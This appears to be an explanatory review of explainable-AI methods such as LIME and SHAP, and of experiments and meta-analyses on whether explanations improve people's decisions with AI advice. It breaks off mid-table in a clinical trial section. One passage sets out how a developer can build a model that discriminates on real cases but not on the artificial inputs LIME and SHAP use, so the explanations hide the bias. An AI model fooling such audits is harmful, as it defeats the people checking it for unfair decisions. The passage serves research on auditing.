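# Do AI explanations improve decisions? Evidence from medicine, public services and finance

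## What kinds of explanation do AI systems give, and what are they for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns decision support, in which a model estimates a risk or suggests a diagnosis and a person makes the final decision. The system shows an explanation alongside the model's output, such as a list of the factors that counted most, a heatmap over an X-ray, or a similar past case. Developers hope these explanations will help people understand the advice and follow it only when it is right. Researchers have tested whether they do with clinicians, public officials, fraud analysts and consumers, and the results depend a good deal on the type of explanation and the type of decision.

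### A risk score with six factors beneath it

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at the public employment service of one European Union country, where counsellors judge how likely people who have lost their jobs are to stay unemployed for a year or more. A machine-learning model helped with that judgement between October 2019 and June 2020. All 156 counsellors saw the model's probability and a grade of low, medium or high risk, which they could keep or replace. Seventy-nine also saw six factors beneath the score.

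For a high-risk candidate, the software listed the six factors that had raised the probability the most, for a low-risk candidate the six that had lowered it the most, and for a medium-risk candidate three of each. The list for a high-risk candidate therefore never included anything in the candidate's favour. A college degree could appear as a factor, and the model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk. The counsellors seem to have believed the opposite, since they tended to lower the grade for graduates.

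A counsellor who reads "college degree: raises risk" learns that the model's output for this candidate is higher than some standard of comparison, and that the degree accounts for part of the difference. The counsellor still has to judge whether graduates at this office really do struggle to find work, and whether this graduate will.

### The main forms

A list of factors is only one explanation form, meaning one kind of reason that a system can show with its advice. Seven forms come up repeatedly, here with a loan application as the example wherever it fits:

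| Explanation form | What the user sees | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | Missed payments raised the risk by 0.30, low income by 0.20 | Why this output? |
| Saliency map | An X-ray with colour over the regions that most influenced the model | Which part of the image mattered? |
| Example-based explanation | Three past applicants with similar records, and whether each repaid | What happened in cases like this? |
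| Counterfactual explanation | With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, the loan would have gone through | What would have to differ? |
| Rule | If there is more than one debt collection account, reject | Which condition settled it? |
| Description of the data | Every input available to the system, its source, and the average for past applicants | What information could the system use? |
| Written explanation | A paragraph of reasons in ordinary sentences | Potentially any of these |

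Feature-based explanations dominate in practice, at least in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI applied some explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most popular. Regulators are cautious about the quality of these methods, however. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, lists inaccuracy, instability and susceptibility to misleading explanations among the limits of current techniques.

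A saliency map uses colour to show how much each pixel or patch of an image influenced a model's output. One way to compute the map is to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Another is to cover one patch at a time and record how far the output falls. Either way, the map shows only location, so a radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung cannot tell from it whether the model responded to the texture of the tissue, a watermark on the film or something else.

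A sensible-looking map is also weak evidence that the map reflects the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the weights that the model learned in training with random numbers and checking whether the map changes substantially, as it should. Two common methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) still recommend the check for every image method, but add that a method can pass it and still be uninformative. They also warn against judging a map by whether it highlights what a human expert would have highlighted. That measures plausibility, and a model can rely on something outside the expert's region even when the map highlights only what is inside it.

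Counterfactual explanations come from a legal argument in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper proposed them for people subject to automated decisions, who need grounds to act and have little use for the internals of a model with millions of variables. A counterfactual explanation states that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another specified score if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it describes the smallest change that would produce the other score. However, many different changes would usually do so, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest may be useless if it involves something the person cannot alter. Example-based explanations involve a comparable choice,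 because someone has to decide what makes two cases similar.

Written explanations differ most in what they are based on. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had a language model put the results of SHAP and several other methods into words, so each sentence was based on a computed result. Other systems learn to write explanations from examples that people wrote for the same predictions. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this kind of explanation "a complete approximation". It gives reasons a person might offer for the output, which may not be how the model reached it.

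Most of these forms of explanation can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as one candidate's risk score. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance with a small decision tree that engineers train to imitate it, or a chart of how predicted risk changes on average as income rises. The two can differ because an input such as debt collection accounts may matter most across all applicants but barely matter for one whose application depends mainly on income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that local explanations can be combined into a global picture, but this requires collecting many of them, and the counsellor sees only one candidate at a time.

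(A developer can sidestep part of this by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Liao and Varshney note that on well-structured data such models often do about as well as opaque ones. Developers frequently choose the opaque model anyway, and then need a separate method to explain it afterwards.)

### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods of that kind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply on cases similar to the one being explained. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the model, without access to its internal workings.

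Their illustration is a patient for whom a model predicts flu. LIME then works as follows:

1. Describe the patient in terms that a person can read, as a row of ones and zeros for the presence or absence of each symptom. For a text the row marks words, and for an image it marks patches of similar pixels.
2. Create many variations of the patient by dropping some of the items at random.
3. Run the model on every variation and record its output.
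4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real patient.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of features, and show its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ is a variation of the case $x$ and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variations closer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The sum measures how badly the simple model imitates the complex one nearby. For the flu patient the result is a short list, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

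Someone using LIME has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, which determines what counts as "nearby", and which readable terms the explanation can use. A poor choice of terms can make the true reason impossible to express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a reason that no selection of image patches could convey. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of the variations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still listed sampling instability among its known problems.

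### SHAP: a fair division of the score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is based on a game theory problem that Lloyd Shapley posed in 1953: how to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contribute different amounts, when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the model's features as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and a base value, which is the output expected when no features are known.

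To compute the shares, start from the base value and reveal the features one at a time, noting how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a move usually depends on what came before, so repeat this for every possible order and average. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$ of features, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

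Here $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those features are known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output from adding feature $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take a model of loan default with two features. The base value is 0.20. Knowing only that the applicant has a low income gives 0.30, knowing only about missed payments gives 0.40, and knowing both gives 0.70. There are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

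| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | **0.20** | **0.30** |

The method attributes 0.20 of the 0.50 rise to income and 0.30 to missed payments. Alone, income would have added only 0.10 and missed payments 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only the final shares cannot tell that 0.20 of the rise depended on the combination.

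This scheme is attractive because of a result by Lundberg and Lee. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must receive nothing, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its share must not fall. With its usual weights, LIME violates at least one of these conditions, though with a particular choice of weights its regression also yields Shapley values. Shapley values can be slow to compute because the number of subsets doubles with each feature and passes a billion at thirty. In practice, software takes samples or exploits the structure of the model. A fast, exact method exists for models built from decision trees, like the one at the employment service.

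It is also unclear what "only income is known" should mean, because most models cannot run with a blank in the payments column. The blank can be filled with payment records from applicants in general or from those with a similar income. If most low earners in the data have also missed payments, the second option might give 0.58 for income alone and 0.46 for missed payments alone, with the base value and the final 0.70 unchanged. The shares would then be 0.31 for income and 0.19 for missed payments, which reverses the ranking even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value reported without stating this choice is "an underdetermined quantity".

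In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared how six attribution methods ranked the factors behind the same predictions and found a median correlation below 0.5 between the rankings. Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods were computing different things. It matters more when a screen labels the results only "main factors", because users can't tell which of those things was computed.

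LIME and SHAP also run the model on artificial combinations of features, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that discriminates when scoring real applicants but not when scoring artificial ones, so that LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless factors.

### What the factors leave open

The loan calculation did not use whether the applicant went on to repay. The shares add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong, so the arithmetic alone cannot show that a prediction is bad. A list of factors can still expose an error indirectly, if a reader who knows the subject sees a factor that makes no sense.

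The shares also don't identify causes. Sarpong and Commey collect three misreadings from published work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the output by the amount of its share, and that a larger share makes it more important in the world the model describes. None of these follows without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative Shapley value in a prediction of diabetes, as if it protected against the disease. Breakfast is more likely a suppressor, an input that helps a model by correcting another input, because a high blood sugar reading is less alarming after a big meal. The college degree at the employment service may be something similar, or graduates who register there may differ from graduates in general, and the factor list can't show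 which.

The figures are also a poor guide to what the applicant should do. In the original example, a typical payment record would lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.30. That drop of 0.40 is larger than the 0.30 share given to missed payments, because the effect of the combination would disappear too. The share at least indicates the right direction in this example. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, a user of SHAP or a similar method cannot in general do better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Raising a feature with a positive share may lower the output, and a model may still use a feature whose share is zero.

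This is because a share compares the applicant's case with a baseline that may be far away, while the applicant wants to know what a change from their current position would do. Similarly, knowing that a hiker stands 500 metres above the car park does not reveal whether the next stretch of path goes up or down. The theorem has exceptions, such as linear models, and the paper's simple remedy is to run the model again with the changed input, many times if necessary. A counterfactual explanation is similar, since it reports an actual change in output. But it too describes only the model, and a loan applicant who follows it could find that the lender has since updated the model.

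### What people want explanations for

Feature lists can still be useful, depending on the job. *Questioning the AI* (2020) argued that the right explanation depends on the user's question, and introduced a bank of such questions, including "why this prediction?", "what would have to change?" and "how good is the system?". In 2025, He and colleagues used that bank to match methods to questions in their loan study. They used SHAP to explain why, a counterfactual method to show how to get a different result, and a what-if tool for whatever the user might want to try. These questions serve at least five purposes.

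Feature lists are easiest to justify as a debugging tool. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. This pattern was an accident of the message headers, so the classifier would have failed on text from elsewhere. An engineer who sees this can fix the data and retrain the classifier. Even for debugging, Bilodeau and colleagues urge caution, because SHAP can miss a spurious feature that direct tests on the model would catch.

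Someone who wants to learn how a model behaves in general, or to audit it, needs more than the top six factors. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) asked experts and end-users which qualities of an explanation matter for which purpose. For auditing, they wanted explanations that are faithful to the model, clear about their own limits and complete. They cared less about completeness when the explanation was meant to support a single decision. Because the employment service's selection rule leaves out factors that pointed the other way, it would be disqualifying for an audit but tolerable for supporting a single decision.

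Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims that an explanation can serve for the person affected by a decision: understanding why it was made, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change next time. A counterfactual about income serves the third aim well, but it is less help to an applicant who was rejected because of an error in a field that the counterfactual does not mention.

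Institutions may also have to provide explanations to comply with the law or satisfy a supervisor, and official bodies define explanation differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare two definitions. US banking agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD wants the people affected to be able to understand how an outcome came about. A table of Shapley values could satisfy an examiner applying the first definition and still be incomprehensible to a borrower.

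The remaining use is checking a single piece of advice, which is the counsellor's situation and the use that researchers study most. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that 50 of 82 papers dealt with decision support, three with improving a model and one with auditing. The goal of decision support is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that explanations should help because people know things about the subject and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see what it is based on. This argument holds only if the person's knowledge is more accurate than the model on the point where they differ, and the counsellor looking at "college degree" cannot tell whether it is.

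A type of explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, even for the same people. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults invented credit decisions with different explanations. Of those who saw a description of the data, 67% could later name the feature that mattered most to the algorithm, and a feature-based explanation raised that share by 18 percentage points. In a case where the algorithm had wrongly rejected an applicant because it did not use relevant information, 51% of the group with the data description challenged the decision, but the share was 11 points lower in the group with the feature-based explanation.

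## How is the effect of an explanation measured, and what is it on average?

Whether the feature-based explanations in Belton and colleagues' credit experiment worked depends on whether one counts what people understood or which errors they challenged. Studies in this field measure four different outcomes, and often measure one of them and draw conclusions about another:

| Outcome | Typical measure |
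|---|---|
| Understanding of the model | Whether the person can name the main factor or predict the model's output |
| Stated trust | How far the person agrees, on a seven-point scale, that the AI is trustworthy |
| Agreement with the AI | How often the final answer matches the advice |
| Correctness of the final decision | How often the final answer is right |

Only the last of these shows whether decisions improved.

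Researchers often measure stated trust because questionnaires are cheap to run. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the measures in use, stresses that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it in general but reject its advice on a particular case. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who expressed more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less trust.

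Explanations can also improve understanding without changing decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn a predictive model's SHAP output into short stories. People who read the stories understood the predictive model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw output, but this did not affect whether they agreed with it.

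Confidence is also a poor proxy for accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered hard questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

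### One hundred cases

Agreement with the AI is the most tempting substitute for measuring whether decisions are correct, because it is a behaviour and often rises when a system shows explanations. Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Overreliance is following the AI's advice in any of the 20 cases where it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it in any of the 80 where it is right.

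| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = **72** | 68 + 4 = **72** |

(Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct decision because there are only two possible answers.)

Agreement with the AI rose by 16 points, but accuracy did not change because the explanations removed eight errors of underreliance and added eight of overreliance. The person also became worse at telling good advice from bad. The share of right advice they followed rose from 75% to 85%, while the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 40% to 80%. The AI alone would have made 80 correct decisions, more than the person made with or without explanations.

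The result depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ the share of right advice that the person follows and $b$ the share of wrong advice that the person follows, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

In the example, explanations raise $a$ by 0.10 and $b$ by 0.40. With $p = 0.8$, the gain is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 and the loss is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so they cancel. If the person behaved in exactly the same way with a better or worse AI, the same explanations would look helpful or harmful:

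| AI is right in | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| 80% of cases | 72% | 72% |
| 95% of cases | 74.3% | 81.8% |

Experimenters can study an AI's mistakes more conveniently by making them half of the test cases, but this can give a different result from a test with the AI's usual error rate. People would probably adjust somewhat to a much better or worse AI.

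The experiment by Marusich and colleagues had results much like those from the 100 cases. They asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and three-quarters also saw a paragraph of reasons, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. The reasons led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

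When an AI is usually right, a score labelled "appropriate reliance" can rise just because people follow the AI a little more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that they had learned to tell right advice from wrong.

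### Two ratios for reliance

The 100 cases don't include what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. When their final answer matches the AI's, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may have thought so all along. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for one answer before the advice appears and another afterwards. They exclude cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases.

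Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong}}$$

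RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI and when to keep their own answer would score 1 on each. The rate of underreliance is 1 − RAIR, and the rate of overreliance is 1 − RSR.

To compute them for the 100 cases, suppose that the person working alone would have got 65 right, and never abandons an answer that the AI shares:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
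|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **72** | **72** |

With explanations, RAIR rises from 10/30 = 0.33 to 18/30 = 0.60, and RSR falls from 12/15 = 0.80 to 4/15 = 0.27. Only 45 of the 100 cases count towards these two ratios. The definition of overreliance is also narrower than before. Without explanations, the person followed eight wrong AI answers but had already made the same mistake in five of those cases, so the AI misled them in only three.

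Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone received advice from a model, and half also saw highlights on the words that LIME had marked as most influential. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result (p = 0.05). RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, was almost identical in the two groups, so a study that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

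This result is better than the one in the 100 cases, since people accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice. But the gain was modest. Final accuracy was 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it, which was not a significant difference, although accuracy improved more from the first answer to the second in the group with highlighting. The model was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the test reviews so that it was right on half, which made its advice no more accurate than chance.

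Later experiments with these ratios have been less favourable. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw example-based explanations, alone or with feature-based ones, had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, so they more often gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The confidence intervals were wide, from about 0 to 33% for the gain and from 1 to 25% for the loss, so it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

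The two-answer procedure is less realistic for the many workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start. Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice. But without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice persuaded someone or just matched what they already thought. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer.

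### What a sound experiment needs

In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues tested a system that predicted the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, during surgery and displayed SHAP explanations alongside each prediction. Five anaesthesiologists judged the risk from data recorded in past operations, and they did better with the system than without it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues accept this as compelling evidence that the system could help. But the study did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because no anaesthesiologist saw the predicted risk without them.

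The anaesthesiologist study had no prediction-only arm, a comparison group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation. Its result could therefore mean that the risk figure produced all of the improvement, that the explanations added to it, or that they did some harm but less than the risk figure's benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated these possibilities by comparing people who had no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve decisions, and explanations had no specific benefit beyond that. The participants were solving two-choice problems with real-world data, which is very different from working in an operating theatre, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the anaesthesiologists. It does show that a system that gives explanations can improve decisions even when the explanations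 contribute nothing.

Comparison with a prediction-only arm cannot show why an explanation has an effect. An extra panel on the screen may slow people down or make the system look competent, whatever the panel contains. Placebo explanations test for this. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds in a study of payment fraud. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If people do as well with these placebos as with SHAP, any benefit from SHAP does not come from the content of its list.

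A related approach is to vary whether the explanation is correct. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Some explanations did not match the species the AI named, which can happen even when the AI names the right one. Incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how accurately they identified birds with its help. So people take in the content of explanations, at least in this task. That is both a risk and an opportunity when a separate model writes the explanations and makes its own mistakes.

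Results also depend on who the participants are. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 tested novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Amarasinghe and colleagues list tasks that researchers have used because they are convenient, such as guessing a stranger's income, identifying someone's profession from a biography and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. Ribeiro and colleagues' case for explanations depends on people knowing the subject, and novices know little about it. A null result from crowdworkers may therefore underestimate the benefit to doctors. Doctors could also benefit less than crowdworkers, if they are busier and less inclined to read the explanations.

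Finally, the score should reflect how much harm each error does. Plain accuracy gives a missed tumour the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan, and a laptop lost to fraud the same weight as a wrongly blocked order for socks. In the 100 cases, explanations prevented eight errors and caused eight others. Patients would be worse off if most of the new errors were missed tumours, but better off if most were unnecessary scans. The share of difficult or fraudulent cases should also be realistic, because it affects how often the AI is wrong.

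An experiment with the real users, task, data and costs is called an application-grounded evaluation. These are rare, and often have only a handful of participants, because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. When Amarasinghe and colleagues rebuilt an earlier fraud experiment along these lines, the benefit it had reported disappeared, but they still had only three analysts. Online experiments can recruit hundreds of people, but those people don't do the job being studied.

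### The pooled results

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, which helps when each one is small. The three relevant meta-analyses measure effects with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) began with 393 articles and could use only nine. Many of the others lacked the necessary figures or had the same people work under several conditions, which mixes the effect of the explanation with that of practice. AI advice with an explanation had an effect of 0.59 compared with no help, and 0.07 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. For the second comparison, the data were consistent with anything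 from a small loss to a moderate gain.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), Felix Haag, an information systems researcher at the University of Bamberg, repeated the analysis with three times as many articles. Haag estimated the effect at 0.52 compared with no help and 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. The second comparison had 7,706 participants, so even this small effect was statistically significant.

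A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *Nature Human Behaviour* addresses the broader question of when combining people and AI is useful. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 100 cases, which follow this pattern, the person alone got 65 right, the combination 72 and the AI alone 80.

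| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Advice with explanation vs advice alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| | Advice with explanation vs no help | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI vs the better of the two alone | 370 effects, 106 experiments | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
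| | Person with AI vs person alone | 370 effects, 106 experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Haag, 2026 | Advice with explanation vs advice alone | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| | Advice with explanation vs no help | 38 comparisons, 4,589 people | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The table shows how misleading a study without a prediction-only arm can be. It measures something like the 0.5 or 0.6 in the comparisons with no help, and most of that seems to come from the advice. (The two figures from each meta-analysis come from partly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea.)

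An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment had about 100 in each group, which is large for this field. So individual studies will often miss such an effect, and those that find a statistically significant one will tend to overestimate it.

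Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the fact. Compared with advice alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain, but the pattern gives little reason to expect better experiments to show a larger benefit.

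Vaccaro and colleagues also compared results with and without explanations. The average effect, measured against the better of the person and the AI, was −0.25 for the 142 results with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. Their comparison is consistent with Haag's, but it is weaker evidence about explanations because the experiments that included them may have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems.

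### What an average near zero can hide

As the 100 cases show, an explanation can change people's behaviour a great deal while the gains and losses cancel out. None of the meta-analyses can detect this, because they pool overall performance and do not separate overreliance from underreliance. The average would also be near zero if people had ignored the explanations, and the two situations need different remedies.

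Effects can also cancel out between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74 for explanations compared with advice alone. A hospital or bank that adds explanations to its system could therefore see a moderate harm or a fairly large benefit, and the average of 0.07 is little help in predicting which. That interval came from only 11 comparisons. Results in Haag's larger collection were more consistent, and most of the variation came from five unusual results. Removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10, so the wide interval in Schemmer's 2022 analysis may partly reflect a few odd experiments.

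The clearest example of a misleading average is the overall figure of −0.23 from Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines two groups of results that went in opposite directions. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The same could be true of explanations, which might help people who are good at the task and mislead those who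 are not, but there were too few studies to test how explanations interact with other conditions.

The type of explanation does not seem to account for much of the variation. In Haag's analysis, the average effect compared with advice alone was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, and the differences were not significant. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals were wide enough to include a small effect in either direction, so the three types cannot yet be ranked. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis cannot show it because it did not measure fit.

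All of these averages also leave out a good deal. Haag included only classification tasks scored by accuracy, and excluded every study in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, a design that suits small groups of specialists. Time, mental effort and learning did not count either. An explanation that halved or doubled the time a caseworker took to reach the same decision would have counted as having no effect.

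## Do highlighted features and image regions help clinicians?

Haag's average leaves out many experiments with medical specialists. But explanations should help clinicians most if Ribeiro and colleagues were right that users who know the subject can spot a prediction made for bad reasons. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* that showed clinicians some predictions made for very bad reasons.

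### A heatmap over the bones

The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed online descriptions of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

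The first two patients came without AI, to establish a baseline. An AI model then gave predictions for the next six. A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw a heatmap over each X-ray, and the other 231 formed a prediction-only arm. For three of the six patients the model was reasonably accurate, and for the other three it was deliberately biased. (The ninth patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to the magazine The Hospitalist.)

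*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the trial, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lung tissue where pneumonia would appear.

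Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
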